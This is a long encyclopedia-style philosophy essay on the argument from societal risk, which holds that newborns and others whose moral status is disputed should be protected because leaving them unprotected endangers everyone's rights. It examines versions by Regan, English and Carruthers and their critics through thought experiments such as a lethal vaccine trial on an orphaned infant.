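# Protecting beings who may lack moral status for the sake of everyone's rights: the argument from societal risk

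## What is the argument from societal risk, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The argument from societal risk is an argument in moral philosophy for protecting beings who may have no rights of their own. Its defenders grant, at least for the sake of discussion, that a newborn may lack whatever gives an ordinary adult her rights. They hold that society should protect newborns anyway, because letting people kill or use them endangers respect for everyone's rights. Similar reasoning applies to late fetuses and permanently unconscious patients. The name is a descriptive label that covers two main versions. Tom Regan, an American philosopher of animal rights, set one out in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). Peter Carruthers based another, in 1992, on contractualism, the view that moral rules are those rational agents would agree to.

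### Humans who seem to lack the basis of rights

Philosophers who try to explain why ordinary adults have rights usually point to some capacity that those adults have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, the usual candidates include awareness of oneself as a being that persists through time, the capacity to govern one's actions by reasoning about them, and the capacity to make moral demands and respond to them. Newborns have none of these capacities yet, permanently unconscious patients no longer have them, and some people with the most severe cognitive disabilities may never have them. Tooley openly drew the consequence in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), arguing that an organism must satisfy a certain condition to have a serious right to life and that human fetuses and infants do not satisfy it.

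Philosophers disagree about how many disabled people are in this position. Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone is. Jeff McMahan replies that some people very probably are, because the brain develops continuously and its development can stop at any stage. Newborns are a clearer example, since nobody thinks they have practical reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* reports that people outside philosophy generally believe infants and cognitively impaired humans matter fully, and as much as unimpaired adults do. They agree much less about fetuses, humans incapable of consciousness, and great apes. The entry surveys the existing theories and finds none that fully accounts for the equal standing of infants and cognitively impaired people without extending it to most animals.

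Suppose a healthy newborn's mother has died in childbirth, nobody can find the father, and the child has no other relatives. Dorf (2016), in *Life Plan, Subject of a Life, or Sentience*, uses an orphan infant to argue against the view that only a being with plans for its life has a right not to be killed. Killing her suddenly and painlessly would frustrate no plan of hers and leave no family in grief, so that view would permit it, a result Dorf calls monstrous. Now suppose that, during a deadly epidemic, researchers want to use this newborn in an early vaccine trial that will kill her. If rights depend on reason or self-awareness, it is not obvious what about her would forbid the trial.

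One natural reply is that the newborn with no relatives would otherwise grow up. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that the mere potential for an attribute does not warrant treating someone as if she already had it. In *Moral Status* (2021), a chapter on bioethics, DeGrazia and Millum instead argue that an injury in infancy can spoil the plans of the person whom the infant becomes, so the rights of that later person already protect the infant. They concede that this does not cover infants whom nobody expects to become persons, whether because of a terminal illness or because someone is going to kill them. The argument therefore does not protect the newborn if the trial is certain to kill her, because there will be no later person whose plans it could spoil.

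### Moral status, direct duties and indirect duties

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Some authors call this "moral standing", including Sebo (2022), whose *Moral Circle Explosion* introduces the idea by contrasting a person with a painting. There can be duties about both. Someone who destroys a beautiful painting for no reason may well act wrongly, but DeGrazia and Millum explain that she wrongs the people who have a claim to it, since a painting cannot be wronged. On their formal definition, X has moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat X and have those obligations for X's sake.

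A moral patient is a being that has moral status, whether or not it can act morally. An adult is normally both a moral patient and a moral agent. If the newborn has moral status, she is a moral patient but not a moral agent.

A direct duty is owed to the being it protects. An indirect duty concerns a being, but the agent owes it to someone else, or has it because of the effects on others. One act can breach both kinds. A man who kills his neighbour's dog breaches a duty to the neighbour and, if dogs have moral status, a duty to the dog as well.

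A being can also have moral status without having rights. DeGrazia and Millum give moral status to every sentient being, meaning every being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, including newborns. They reserve rights for a smaller group because rights give a stronger protection, which stops others from sacrificing an individual whenever the total benefit is large enough. Other authors hold that moral status comes in degrees, and that only the highest, "full" moral status, carries this protection. On all these views the newborn's pain counts for something, but it remains open whether she has the kind of protection that would stop the vaccine trial even if it saved thousands. The argument from societal risk is relevant to these views too, wherever a being may lack full status or rights.

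### The argument from marginal cases

The same newborn figures in the debate about animals. Whatever capacity a philosopher names as the reason why animals lack moral status, some humans lack it too. The argument from marginal cases makes a challenge out of this. With the wording slightly simplified, the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* has three steps:

1. If people are justified in denying moral status to animals, they are justified in denying it to humans whose capacities are no greater, such as infants and people with very severe cognitive disabilities.
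2. They are not justified in denying it to those humans.
3. So they are not justified in denying it to animals.

Peter Singer, the utilitarian who wrote *Animal Liberation*, presents the point as a dilemma. If only humans have a relevant property, some humans lack it, and if all humans have it, most animals do too. Some critics find the comparison offensive. Others answer that being human is what counts, but they must then explain why belonging to a biological species matters so much morally. A few philosophers reject step 2 and accept that some humans have no moral status. Not many others are willing to accept this, because it seems to permit experiments on newborns.

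Most people are surest of a practical judgement, that nobody may kill the newborn. Step 2 is a claim about why: she matters for her own sake. Someone who accepts the argument from societal risk can instead explain the ban on killing her by its benefits to other people, and so keep the ban while leaving her status open. Certainty about the ban then gives much less support to step 2. This removes one common reason for thinking that step 2 must be true, though it doesn't show that step 2 is false.

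### The premises

Applied to any kind of being whose status is in dispute, the argument runs:

1. Beings of this kind may lack moral status.
2. If a society leaves them unprotected, violations of the rights of undisputed rights-holders become more likely.
3. Protecting them costs less than that added risk.
4. So the society should protect them.

Undisputed rights-holders are those whose rights no party to the debate denies, chiefly ordinary adults.

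Premise 1 depends on the moral question of which capacity gives a being moral status, and on whether a newborn has that capacity, which is a factual question for psychology and neuroscience. The premise identifies the cases in which the argument is needed, but it doesn't support the conclusion. If the newborn has full moral status, people already owe her protection, and the danger to others is at most an extra reason to protect her.

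Premise 2 is a causal claim, so moral theory cannot establish it. *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes two ways it might be true. One starts from the difficulty of drawing a line. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that most of the capacities that might ground moral status come in degrees, so a theory has to settle how much is enough. If the law let researchers use anyone below some level of self-awareness, people would disagree about where to set the level, and some would set it high enough to exclude humans with full status whom they already despise. *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of people with drug convictions. A simple rule that protects every human makes that mistake less likely.

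The other route is through character. People who grow used to killing newborns, or to watching others do it, might become more willing to mistreat adults, even if they know exactly where the law draws the line. Both routes involve changes in what may be called the moral climate, the shared attitudes, habits and rules that make people more or less likely to respect rights. Premise 2 concerns a practice because a single undiscovered killing, though it could coarsen the killer, would hardly alter this climate.

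Premise 3 combines a factual estimate with a moral weighing. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a country has ten million adults, and that permission to kill unwanted newborns would raise each adult's yearly chance of dying by violence by one in a million. The expected result is ten extra deaths a year. Few people would think caring for some abandoned infants too great a burden if it prevented those deaths. Yet the increase would be very hard to observe, because if about a hundred people a year already die by violence in that country, chance alone typically moves the figure by about ten in either direction. So the argument can have practical force even when the risk is too small to measure readily. This helps its defenders, but it should also make readers wary.

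The weighing is moral because it requires deciding how a burden on taxpayers or patients compares with the violation of a right. In the vaccine case, the harm from protecting the newborn includes the loss of people whom an earlier vaccine would have saved, and it could be very large. DeGrazia and Millum judge that giving infants legal rights brings great social benefits and imposes a modest to negligible burden. But they are considering the law in general. One benefit they count is avoiding the confusion and distress that a society would suffer if it permitted such research on infants, which is a different benefit from reducing attacks on adults.

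Getting from 1–3 to 4 also requires the moral premise that a society should reduce a danger to people's rights when the means of doing so are less burdensome than the danger. Statements of the argument easily leave this premise out. Most moral theories are compatible with something like it. A utilitarian, who judges policies by their total effect on welfare, can accept it without treating rights as basic, and could favour treating all humans as if they had full status for this reason. But the premise needs qualifying, because if a society could secure the same safety with less burden, say by more strictly enforcing the laws that protect adults, the comparison in premise 3 would not by itself justify protecting the newborn.

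The conclusion is that a society should protect her, not that she has moral status. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, such reasons are "not for the sake of that being", so the duty they support is indirect.

### Ownership, offence and doubt

Three other arguments that are easy to confuse with this one reach the same practical conclusion about many beings of uncertain status. The example of the newborn with no relatives was chosen partly because it distinguishes between the arguments.

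The argument from ownership, or more broadly from other people's claims, says that harming a being is wrong because the being belongs to someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares pets with cars: whoever destroys your car harms you. Few people now think that parents own their children, but some still use a milder version of the argument, on which outsiders must respect the ties between a disabled person and her family. *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that little remains of the person's claim if her relatives die or abandon her. The newborn starts life in that position, so the argument gives the researchers no reason to leave her alone. The argument from societal risk still applies to her. Its defenders may even think her case a more dangerous precedent than others, since a society that permits the killing of those without families teaches its members that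 their safety depends on having someone to object.

An argument from offence appeals instead to the feelings of third parties. Someone who cuts down an old tree in the town square for fun upsets the people who care about it, and so does someone who is cruel to animals in public. Many strangers would be horrified by the vaccine trial, so this argument gives the newborn some protection, but only as long as people know about the trial and mind it. DeGrazia and Millum test the idea on a bird that belongs to nobody and that someone beats to death where no other person will ever find out. The secrecy prevents any offence, but the cruelty still seems wrong. The arguments from offence and societal risk differ most clearly in a society where killing unwanted newborns has become routine and upsets no one. The appeal to offence gives no reason to protect newborns there, but a defender of the argument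 from societal risk might well take the general calm as evidence that the moral climate had already changed for the worse. Regan, in Dorf's summary, set aside the "sentimental" value that infants have for parents and others before he gave his own reason for protecting them.

The argument from doubt is the easiest to confuse with the argument from societal risk, because premise 1 contains the word "may". On the argument from doubt, the newborn should be protected because she might have full moral status, and a mistake would wrong her terribly. *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* proposes a similar approach to people with severe cognitive disabilities. It suggests a strong presumption that every human being has full moral status, because assessors tend to underestimate such people and misjudging them does them great harm. The entry concedes that if tests were accurate enough and assessors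 reliable enough, the presumption could be overturned and some humans would lose their protection.

The possible victim in the argument from doubt is the newborn herself, whereas the possible victims in the argument from societal risk are other people. The case for protecting her in the argument from doubt therefore weakens as the probability that she has moral status falls. Suppose researchers proved that she has none. The argument from doubt would then give no reason to spare her, but premise 2 would be just as plausible as before, because it depends on how people behave once their society lets them kill newborns.

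## How have philosophers argued that newborns should be treated as if they had rights?

Two early versions of the argument come from the abortion debate of the 1970s, where a philosopher who accepted Tooley's premises but opposed infanticide needed another reason to forbid it. The first appeared in S. I. Benn's "Abortion, Infanticide, and Respect for Persons" (1973), and Jane English published the second two years later.

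### English on beings that resemble persons

English (1975), in *Abortion and the Concept of a Person*, argued that the morality of abortion does not depend on whether a fetus is a person, a question she thought had no conclusive answer. She described the concept of a person as a cluster of biological, psychological, rational, social and legal features, with no short list that decides every case. A fetus has few of these features, a newborn has many more, and a two-year-old has more still. English therefore considered both possibilities, arguing that a woman may often end a pregnancy in self-defence even if the fetus is a person, and that killing a fetus may be wrong even if it is not. Her reasoning for the second claim bears on newborns.

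English starts from the claim that torturing dogs for fun is wrong, although dogs are not persons. She argues that adding up each act's effects on people, such as the torturer going on to mistreat them, cannot explain why, because it would excuse a man who tortured dogs on a desert island or who died soon afterwards. The prohibition has to be general, so she looks at the consequences of whole sets of rules. Here she borrows from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. They would need rules that ordinary people can learn and apply, and such rules work through feelings. Sympathy and compassion do much to keep people from killing one another, and these feelings extend to beings that are like persons without being persons.

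English called the resulting requirement "coherence of attitudes". Rules that let people treat such beings in ways nobody should treat a person would undermine the sympathies on which the protection of persons depends. She mentioned a report from New York about nurses who had to alternate between caring for infants born six weeks early and disposing of viable fetuses aborted at 24 weeks. She thought nobody can be asked to treat such similar beings so differently. A fetus in the first weeks of pregnancy has far fewer features that evoke sympathy, so English allowed early abortion for fairly modest reasons and required weightier ones as the pregnancy advanced.

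English's main subject is the fetus, but she compares it with the newborn. She argues that treating a fetus cavalierly a week before birth is dangerous because adults must give newborns their full sympathy and care. Killing newborns would conflict with the same attitudes at least as much. It is less clear how strongly this argument protects newborns. Tooley had claimed that people may always drown newborn kittens, and English replied that they may do so only when the kittens' survival would cause some hardship. On her view, kittens get their rights "second-hand", through people's need for coherent attitudes, and the interests of full persons often override those rights. A newborn resembles an adult far more than a kitten does. Still, if a newborn's rights are also second-hand, researchers can ask how many adult lives a vaccine would have to save to outweigh them, and English doesn't say how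 to decide.

She acknowledged that her argument depends on a factual claim. She remarked that necrophiliacs, like people who torture dogs, should not be trusted with living people. In a note she added that if they can be trusted, the customs protecting corpses are mistaken, since it "all depends on the facts of psychology". By the same reasoning, her case for protecting newborns would fail if people could kill newborns and remain just as considerate towards adults. She offered no research on whether they could.

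Her reliance on feeling raises another problem, which she mentions when discussing other writers. The legal scholar John Noonan refused to let personhood depend on the sentiments a being evokes, because people could then exclude other races by learning to view them unsentimentally. English can reply that members of other races are already persons and have rights whether or not anyone sympathizes with them. She can't say this about newborns if they are not persons. If a culture had learned to view newborns coldly, its attitudes might be coherent, and English would have no grounds to object unless that coldness also affected how people treated adults.

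### Regan on infants

Regan developed a theory of rights with animals in mind. The theory centers on the "subject-of-a-life", which Regan (2004), in a new preface to *The Case for Animal Rights*, describes as a being with a unified mental life. Such a being perceives, believes, desires, remembers, anticipates, plans and intends, and what happens to it matters to it. Regan argues that every subject-of-a-life has inherent value, which does not depend on how happy, talented or useful the individual is. Inherent value has no degrees, so a rabbit has as much of it as a human. Any being with inherent value has a right to respectful treatment, and nobody may justify intentionally harming it by adding up the benefits to others.

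Regan held that being a subject-of-a-life is sufficient for inherent value, and so for rights, but he did not claim that it is necessary. A being that is not a subject might have rights on some other ground. Regan also believed that nobody knows exactly where in the animal kingdom subjects-of-a-life first appear. To avoid most disputes, he drew the line high, at mentally normal mammals aged a year or more, and insisted that beings below it might also be subjects. A human newborn is far below that line, so Regan's criterion does not settle whether she has rights.

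Regan takes up her case on pages 319–21 of the book. According to Dorf, he supposes there, at least for argument's sake, that infants and "soon-to-be-born human beings" are not subjects-of-a-life, but denies that people may do whatever they want to them. On this reading, Regan's reason is that treating them as mere things would be at odds with a culture of respect for individual rights, which people have reason to foster. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book on the moral standing of animals, Carruthers (1992) similarly says that Regan recommends treating babies as if they had the same rights as everyone else, to encourage a moral climate in which people take individual rights seriously. Carruthers also says Regan concedes that babies up to the age of one, at least, "will not count as having rights". That does not follow from a merely sufficient condition, since a baby who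 fails to meet it might still have rights.

Regan's uncertainty about where to draw the line suggests a second reason for the same policy. The philosopher Evelyn Pluhar, in a comment published with Regan's preface, says that he always gave the benefit of the doubt to members of other species that might be subjects-of-a-life. She would lower the age for humans too, citing research suggesting that babies well under a year old recognise unjust behaviour and get angry on behalf of its victims. If she is right, an eight-month-old has rights of her own, and Regan need not appeal to the moral climate to protect her. Such findings also make it more plausible that slightly younger babies are subjects, and leave fewer infants for whom the moral climate is the only reason for protection.

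At the opposite extreme, an infant born without most of her brain is very unlikely to be a subject-of-a-life, so her protection would rest almost entirely on the appeal to the moral climate. The phrase "as if they had rights" applies to both reasons, which obscures the difference between them.

### Whether Regan can consistently use the argument

On pages 319–21, Regan recommends a policy towards infants because of its effect on respect for other people's rights, even though he attacked theories on which duties concerning animals are really duties to people. In a 1985 essay reproduced in *Animal Nations*, he complains that contract theories protect a dog only for the sake of the people who love it, and that farm animals and laboratory rats, which few people love, get much less protection or none. He also denied that good consequences overall could justify violating an individual's rights.

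Strictly speaking, the positions are consistent. Regan objected to indirect duty theories because they leave out what we owe directly to animals who are subjects-of-a-life. This doesn't commit him to saying that every duty is direct. If a newborn has no rights, we may have only indirect duties concerning her. Regan also forbids harming one rights-holder to benefit others, but sparing the newborn because of the consequences need not involve that. When the researchers abandon their trial, some patients may die in the epidemic, but nobody has used those patients as a resource. Late fetuses are a harder case because protecting them restricts what a pregnant woman may do, and Dorf points out that one could use the same reasoning against all abortions.

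Regan's method raises a more serious difficulty. He chose between moral theories partly by how well they match the beliefs people hold after careful and impartial reflection. In *The Day May Come*, an article on legal rights for animals, Regan (2004) applies this test to young children. He imagines people selecting some of the poorest and least cared-for children under the age of two, and killing them or invading their bodies in the hope of finding medicines for others. He says that any moral philosopher worthy of the name will condemn this. But a theory must also account for the wrong done to the children themselves, and he argues that Kant's theory, Rawls's contract theory and utilitarianism all fail to do this. He concludes that the only adequate account is that the children have basic rights to life and bodily integrity.

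The vaccine trial is almost the same as the experiment on the toddlers, but with a younger child. Most people who condemn the experiment would condemn the trial for the same reason, which is what the researchers do to the child. An appeal to the moral climate cannot account for that reason, so Regan's argument about newborns seems to fail the test he used to reject rival views.

Regan's 2004 article counts nearly all children under two as subjects-of-a-life, and credits them with memories, expectations about the future, and reason. Read literally, this includes newborns, so he would need the appeal to the moral climate only for a small minority of infants and perhaps for late fetuses. But it is hard to believe that a day-old baby has expectations about the future in any sense that would help him, and Regan gives no evidence that she does. He may have had toddlers in mind. His preface of the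 same year still draws the line at a year or more, which is consistent with the article because he never said that babies below the line were not subjects.

Regan also cannot protect the newborn by appealing to what she will become, because in the same article he gives three objections to grounding rights in potential. A seventeen-year-old American is a potential voter but has no right to vote yet. If potential persons had the rights of persons, most and possibly all abortions would violate those rights. And some children will never become persons in the full sense, because of heredity or injury, yet people believe that these children have rights too. Regan therefore has to show that newborns are already subjects-of-a-life or find another basis for their rights. Otherwise, he can offer them only the benefit of the doubt and the appeal to the moral climate.

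### Carruthers's objections

Carruthers makes two criticisms of the passage. The first is that treating babies as if they had rights is not the same as their having them, and he claims that his own contractualist argument delivers actual rights. The best reply is that Regan was answering a question about conduct. A law against killing newborns protects them equally well whether legislators believe that newborns have moral rights or only that people should act as though they did. Similarly, as Regan notes in another context, the law treats corporations and ships as persons, and nobody infers that a ship can be wronged.

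The reply is weaker where the law can't be enforced. A doctor who believes that the newborn has a right to life has a reason not to kill her even if nobody would find out, but one who believes only that society is safer when people act as if she had that right may wonder whether a single secret killing would make any difference. English's insistence on general rules helps only if the doctor has absorbed the rule so deeply that he doesn't ask this question. The policy may therefore work best among people who think the newborn's rights are real. If so, a philosopher who publicly defends it on Regan's grounds risks weakening the attitude he wants to preserve.

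Carruthers also criticises Regan for not explaining how respecting rights that babies do not have would lead people to respect the rights that others do have, which he finds "far from clear". The only obvious explanation he sees is creeping abuse, in which people who get used to denying rights to some humans come to ignore the rights of others. He regards this as his own argument without its contractualist setting. English had offered another possible explanation eight years before Regan's book, when she claimed that sympathy for persons cannot survive callousness towards beings very like them.

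Permission to kill newborns seems unlikely to make people afraid for themselves in the way that a series of unpunished murders would. Jeremy Bentham wrote that infanticide does not give "the slightest inquietude to the most timid imagination", because anyone who learns of it is already too old to be a victim. Peter Singer quotes him with approval in *Discussing infanticide* (2013). The same reasoning would not apply to killing people with severe dementia, since any adult might develop it. If killing newborns endangers adults, it must do so some other way, for example by changing people's habits of feeling or by spreading the reasons they give for excluding newborns.

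A letter in *The New York Review of Books* relies on the idea that such reasons spread. Replying to the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who had denied that infants are persons, the writer warned that people who take rights from the powerless in theory will soon take them in practice. As evidence, the writer cited the millions murdered in the twentieth century by killers who supposed that their victims lacked human rights. But vast numbers of those victims were people whose rights are not in dispute. Their murders show how dangerous it is to deny such people's rights, but Regan needs evidence that a society is more likely to do so if it denies rights to newborns.

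### Dorf's objection from sentience

Dorf reaches roughly the same conclusion as Regan but finds Regan's argument "quite troubling". He argues that because infants and late fetuses are sentient, they are not mere things, and that whether they matter morally is not an open question. He thinks they have interests of their own in avoiding suffering and in continuing to live. He and Sherry Colb defend the same position in *Beating Hearts*, their book on abortion and animal rights. If they are right, the newborn in the vaccine trial has a claim against the researchers regardless of how her death would affect the behaviour of adults.

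Part of the disagreement comes from Regan's view of pain. On Dorf's reading, Regan holds that pain alone is not suffering, because suffering must last for some time, and he seems to think that only a subject-of-a-life can suffer. His criterion would then not protect a being that felt pain but was not a subject-of-a-life. But because the criterion is only a sufficient condition, Regan could add sentience as another and keep everything he says about subjects-of-a-life.

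Regan's criterion can also be read more broadly. Nathan Nobis, a philosopher who works on animal ethics, describes subjects-of-a-life as, roughly, conscious, sentient beings with experiential welfare, meaning their lives go better or worse for them as they experience them. On this reading, a newborn who feels hunger and comfort may well qualify, and then Regan and Dorf hardly disagree about her. But Regan's own list, though it emphasises welfare, also includes memory, anticipation and planning. If sentience were enough, it is hard to see why he would have drawn his cautious line as late as one year.

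The reply that most helps Regan's argument is that newborns are sentient, but their sentience may require only that people take their pain into account. On a view like DeGrazia and Millum's, sentience alone would not give a newborn rights, and the researchers could make the vaccine trial painless. Dorf answers that a painless death still deprives her of the rest of her life, whether or not she had any plans for it. This is also true of a calf, and Dorf accepts that sentient animals have a right not to be killed too. Someone who thinks that researchers may kill mice to develop a vaccine therefore cannot adopt his reason for sparing the newborn without reconsidering whether they may kill the mice. Such a person may still want an argument for protecting newborns that is based on the effects on everyone else.

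An appeal to sentience does not support protecting a permanently unconscious patient. Suppose she left no instructions and has no family, and a hospital wants to remove her heart while she is still alive. Dorf's objection gives the surgeons no reason to refuse, but Regan's concern for the moral climate might.

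## Can effects on society give infants and senile people real rights?

Carruthers complained that Regan's argument shows only that we should treat babies as if they had rights. He thinks a similar appeal to social effects can show that babies do have rights, if contractualism is true. On a contractualist view, a being has a right if rational agents would agree to rules that give it one, and their reasons for agreeing need not be about the being itself.

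### Morality as an agreement between rational agents

Carruthers works with two versions of contractualism. In Rawls's version, rational agents choose rules for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know the general facts of psychology and economics but not their own talents, tastes, plans or social position. They choose out of self-interest, wanting things like happiness and freedom that will be useful whoever they turn out to be. Nobody can tailor the rules to suit herself, so the outcome should be fair. In Thomas Scanlon's version, people know who they are, but above all they want to reach a free agreement. The moral rules are those that nobody with this aim could reasonably reject. In *The Animals Issue*, a later essay with the same title as his 1992 book, Carruthers compares this to giving everyone a veto, which people use only if some agreement would still be possible.

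Carruthers adds to both versions the restriction that the contractors may not appeal to any moral beliefs. The contract is meant to explain where morality comes from, so it cannot start from moral beliefs. Carruthers admits that some contractualists reject this restriction. The restriction is important here because it prevents a contractor from simply saying that babies deserve protection.

The essay also defines a rational agent strictly, as one that can govern its behaviour by universal rules, such as a rule against lying, and can think about the costs and benefits if most people in a community adopted a given rule. Newborns and people with advanced dementia can do neither, and Carruthers assumes the same of all animals, including the great apes.

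Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the contractors know that they are rational agents, so self-interest gives them no obvious reason to protect anyone who isn't. Scanlon's version lets people veto rules that leave them out, as women would, but babies can't do this. Adults who love babies don't seem able to object for them either. In *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers denies that animal lovers may reject a rule merely because they care deeply about animals. Other people care just as deeply about how their neighbours dress, make love or worship, and if every such concern counted, someone could reject any rule. The same reasoning seems to apply to people who love babies.

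Carruthers treats this as a threat to contractualism. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut on a one-way journey out of the solar system with her grandfather. The grandfather becomes senile, and Astrid, out of boredom, starts using him as a dartboard. Nobody else will ever find out or be upset. If only rational agents have moral standing, it is hard to see whose rights she violates, yet almost everyone will think she acts very wrongly.

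Contractualists have tried several ways to include such people. One is to appoint some contractors to represent those who cannot bargain, as a lawyer might represent a dog in a dispute over its owner's will. Carruthers objects, in the case of animals, that nobody would appoint these representatives without already believing that animals deserve protection. He also sees no reason why mountains and old buildings shouldn't then have representatives too. Scanlon is less strict and, according to *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (Elmore 2021), leaves room for an account in which trustees represent beings that are not rational.

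Rawls lets his contractors choose on behalf of family lines, which would protect every human, since all humans descend from rational agents. Carruthers thinks this fits Rawls's theory well enough, because people behind the veil know that they will probably have children and love them. The approach fails in Scanlon's version, where some people know that they will never have children and might reasonably reject a rule that protects family lines. The possibility that any adult might become senile is not enough either, because some people hope that someone will kill them quickly if that happens. Carruthers also doubts that a contractor who became senile would still be the same person. If she wouldn't be, protecting the senile person would not protect the contractor.

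In *Justice at the Margins*, Bauer and Svolba defend an idea related to this last one. They argue that contractors behind the veil would give rights to everyone in whom they can recognise themselves. A contractor might imagine living another person's life, or might just think that she could have been in that person's position if things had gone differently. Bauer and Svolba believe that we cannot recognise ourselves in a cat in this way. If they are right, people with very severe cognitive disabilities have rights under the contract regardless of how neglecting them would affect society. But a contractor would then have to treat whether she can reason as an open question, even while she bargains. Carruthers considers something similar in discussing Regan's proposal that the contractors should not know their own species. He grants that they could set aside the knowledge that they are rational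 agents, but objects that contractualism would then no longer explain morality as something rational agents construct in order to live together.

### The slippery slope argument

*Contractualism and Animals* therefore looks at what would happen in a society that gave rights only to rational agents. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. There is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, between an adult of low intelligence and one with a very severe cognitive disability, or between an ordinary old person and a severely senile one.
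2. Most people are not theorists, and need moral rules that are stable and easy to understand.
3. So if the rules withheld rights from some humans for not being rational agents, people would draw further distinctions, and some rational agents would lose protection.
4. The contractors can foresee this, and each of them has reason to fear it.
5. A rule that gives the same basic rights to every human avoids the danger, because the boundary between humans and other animals is sharp.
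6. So the contractors would agree to that rule, and every human has those rights.

Step 2 answers an objection based on a theory in which people's rights grow stronger as they become more rational. Under this theory, if someone argued that babies lack full rights, that babies shade into adults, and that genocide is therefore permissible, one could easily reply that children gain full rights by growing up. Carruthers accepts that the theory is coherent and the reply is correct, but he doesn't trust ordinary people to keep this reasoning in mind. He thinks that speaking in terms that deny rights to some humans invites others to look for more humans to exclude, and he expects "creeping abuse" of people whom others regard as sexually deviant or unintelligent.

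People of low intelligence and gay people would be in danger for different reasons. An official could sincerely misclassify people of low intelligence because they are near the boundary that the rule draws. Gay people are far from that boundary, so the rule would endanger them only if it encouraged a more general habit of asking which humans count. The lack of a sharp line in step 1 doesn't explain that habit. Carruthers offers no evidence that either kind of abuse would follow, though he may think the contractors need little evidence because they risk persecution.

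But the contractors could also lose by protecting everyone. In the vaccine trial, sparing the newborn means that some people die of the disease, and a contractor might be one of them. Boonin-Vail, who grants contractualism for the sake of argument in the 1994 article *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, interprets Carruthers's contractors as choosing the rules with the least bad worst outcome. That would not settle the matter, because dying for lack of a vaccine is about as bad as being killed by a persecutor. To reach step 6, Carruthers needs the claim that the harm from protecting everyone is smaller than the risk it removes. Any version of the argument from societal risk needs this claim, but he does not defend it.

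*Contractualism on animals (1)*, a handout for Carruthers's lecture course on life and death, lists "two successful (?) arguments" for giving all humans moral standing, with an argument from natural sympathy in place of the slippery slope. Humans naturally sympathize with the suffering of those who share human form. If the rules allowed people to set this sympathy aside whenever babies or old people became inconvenient, those who managed to do so might become capable of setting it aside for anyone. This argument is close to English's argument about coherent attitudes and, unlike the slippery slope, doesn't depend on whether people can tell who is a rational agent. It also explains the danger to gay people better than the slippery slope does, since someone who has learned to suppress sympathy for one kind of human may find it easier to suppress it for another.

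### Social stability and the blocked mine

Carruthers's other argument in 1992 starts from the purpose of the contract, which is to make stable cooperation possible. Rules can't do this if people can't bring themselves to follow them. The later essay adds that people must be able to follow the rules without being brainwashed, since no rational agent would consent to that. People care about their children and aged parents as intensely as about anything, whether or not these relatives can reason. Many could not live by rules that denied their relatives moral standing. The contractors know this, so they should give standing to all humans.

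Carruthers argues that the contractors could not keep the peace with a weaker rule that only required everyone to respect other people's deepest concerns. This rule would protect your child because you love her, but only in the way that it protects your property. Suppose that I am stuck in a mine shaft and your Mercedes blocks my way out, because you use the entrance as a garage during the week. I face a wait of five days, though my life may not be in danger. If destroying the car is the only way to get out sooner, I may destroy it however fond of it you are, and you would surely accept that I had acted reasonably. But if I could get out only by destroying your child, no parent could calmly accept my doing so.

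The example shows convincingly that the child needs much stronger protection than the car, but it is less clear that she needs rights of her own. The contractors could instead give parents a right that nobody harm their children, one so strong that a five-day wait would come nowhere near overriding it. Parents could accept that rule for as long as they were alive. But their right may lapse when they die, and most parents want their children to be safe after that too. This is a good reason for the contractors to give the right to the child.

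In Carruthers's later essay, this becomes the "main" argument, and a note refers readers to the 1992 book for the others. The threat now comes from the state rather than a trapped stranger. If infants and senile people had only the protection that property has, officials could use infants in painful experiments or kill old people for their organs whenever the public interest favoured it, so long as they compensated the relatives. The relatives would resist violently and join forces with others in the same position. Since the contractors can foresee this, they should rule out such treatment from the start.

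But the newborn in the vaccine trial has no relatives. If the law let researchers use only unclaimed infants, no parent would have to fight for a child. Carruthers could reply that parents sometimes die young, so all parents have reason to want orphans protected. This covers a child who loses her family later, but hardly one whose parents abandon her at birth. For her, Carruthers needs the slippery slope or the argument from sympathy. Resting the case mainly on stability therefore leaves a gap that the book's pair of arguments did not have.

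### Whether these rights are second-class

The reasons that these arguments give the contractors concern only rational agents, who want to be safe and live in peace. Carruthers denies that this gives infants and senile people "second class moral citizenship", because the indirect route by which they get moral standing does not affect the standing they get. He adds that humans need not all have the same rights, since it would make little sense to give a right to autonomy to someone who cannot be autonomous. But an infant's right not to be killed would be just as real as an adult's.

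Suppose a country naturalises foreigners because its economy needs workers. An official who later refuses to let one of them vote violates her rights, even if the economy does not suffer. Similarly, if the rules give Astrid's grandfather a right to life, Astrid violates it by killing him, even though nothing that happens in her rocket can affect society. A doctor who secretly killed a newborn would violate the newborn's right in the same way, whereas on Regan's argument the newborn may have no such right.

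This advantage depends entirely on contractualism. On most other moral theories, a being may lack a right even if it is useful for everyone to believe it has one. Carruthers recognises no such gap, because he thinks the correct moral principles simply are the ones the contractors would choose. A critic who rejects contractualism can reply that Carruthers has shown only which rule people have reason to adopt, which is about as much as Regan had already claimed.

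Even under contractualism, some social changes would remove the reasons for newborns' rights but not for the contractors' own. A society's courts and schools might prevent creeping abuse so reliably that leaving newborns without rights endangered nobody, and its people might feel no special attachment to infants. The contractors would still insist on rights for themselves, but they would have lost their reasons for giving them to newborns. Carvalho (2007), in *O estatuto moral dos animais em questão*, endorses a criticism of this kind by DeGrazia. She argues that it would be wrong to deny these humans moral status even if we were certain that no slippery slope or instability would follow. Carruthers can answer that the contractors are making rules for people as they are, and that parental love is a fixed part of human nature. This answer supports the argument from stability better than the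 slippery slope argument, since a society might well become better at preventing abuse.

### Whether the arguments keep animals out

Carruthers sums up his position as "Humans in, animals out", and the slippery slope argument does seem to support rights for humans but not for animals. As he says, if someone argued that animals have no rights, that babies therefore have none, and that extermination is therefore permissible, even people who shared that person's aims would not take them seriously. Boonin-Vail agrees that contractors need not fear that denying rights to animals would endanger their own.

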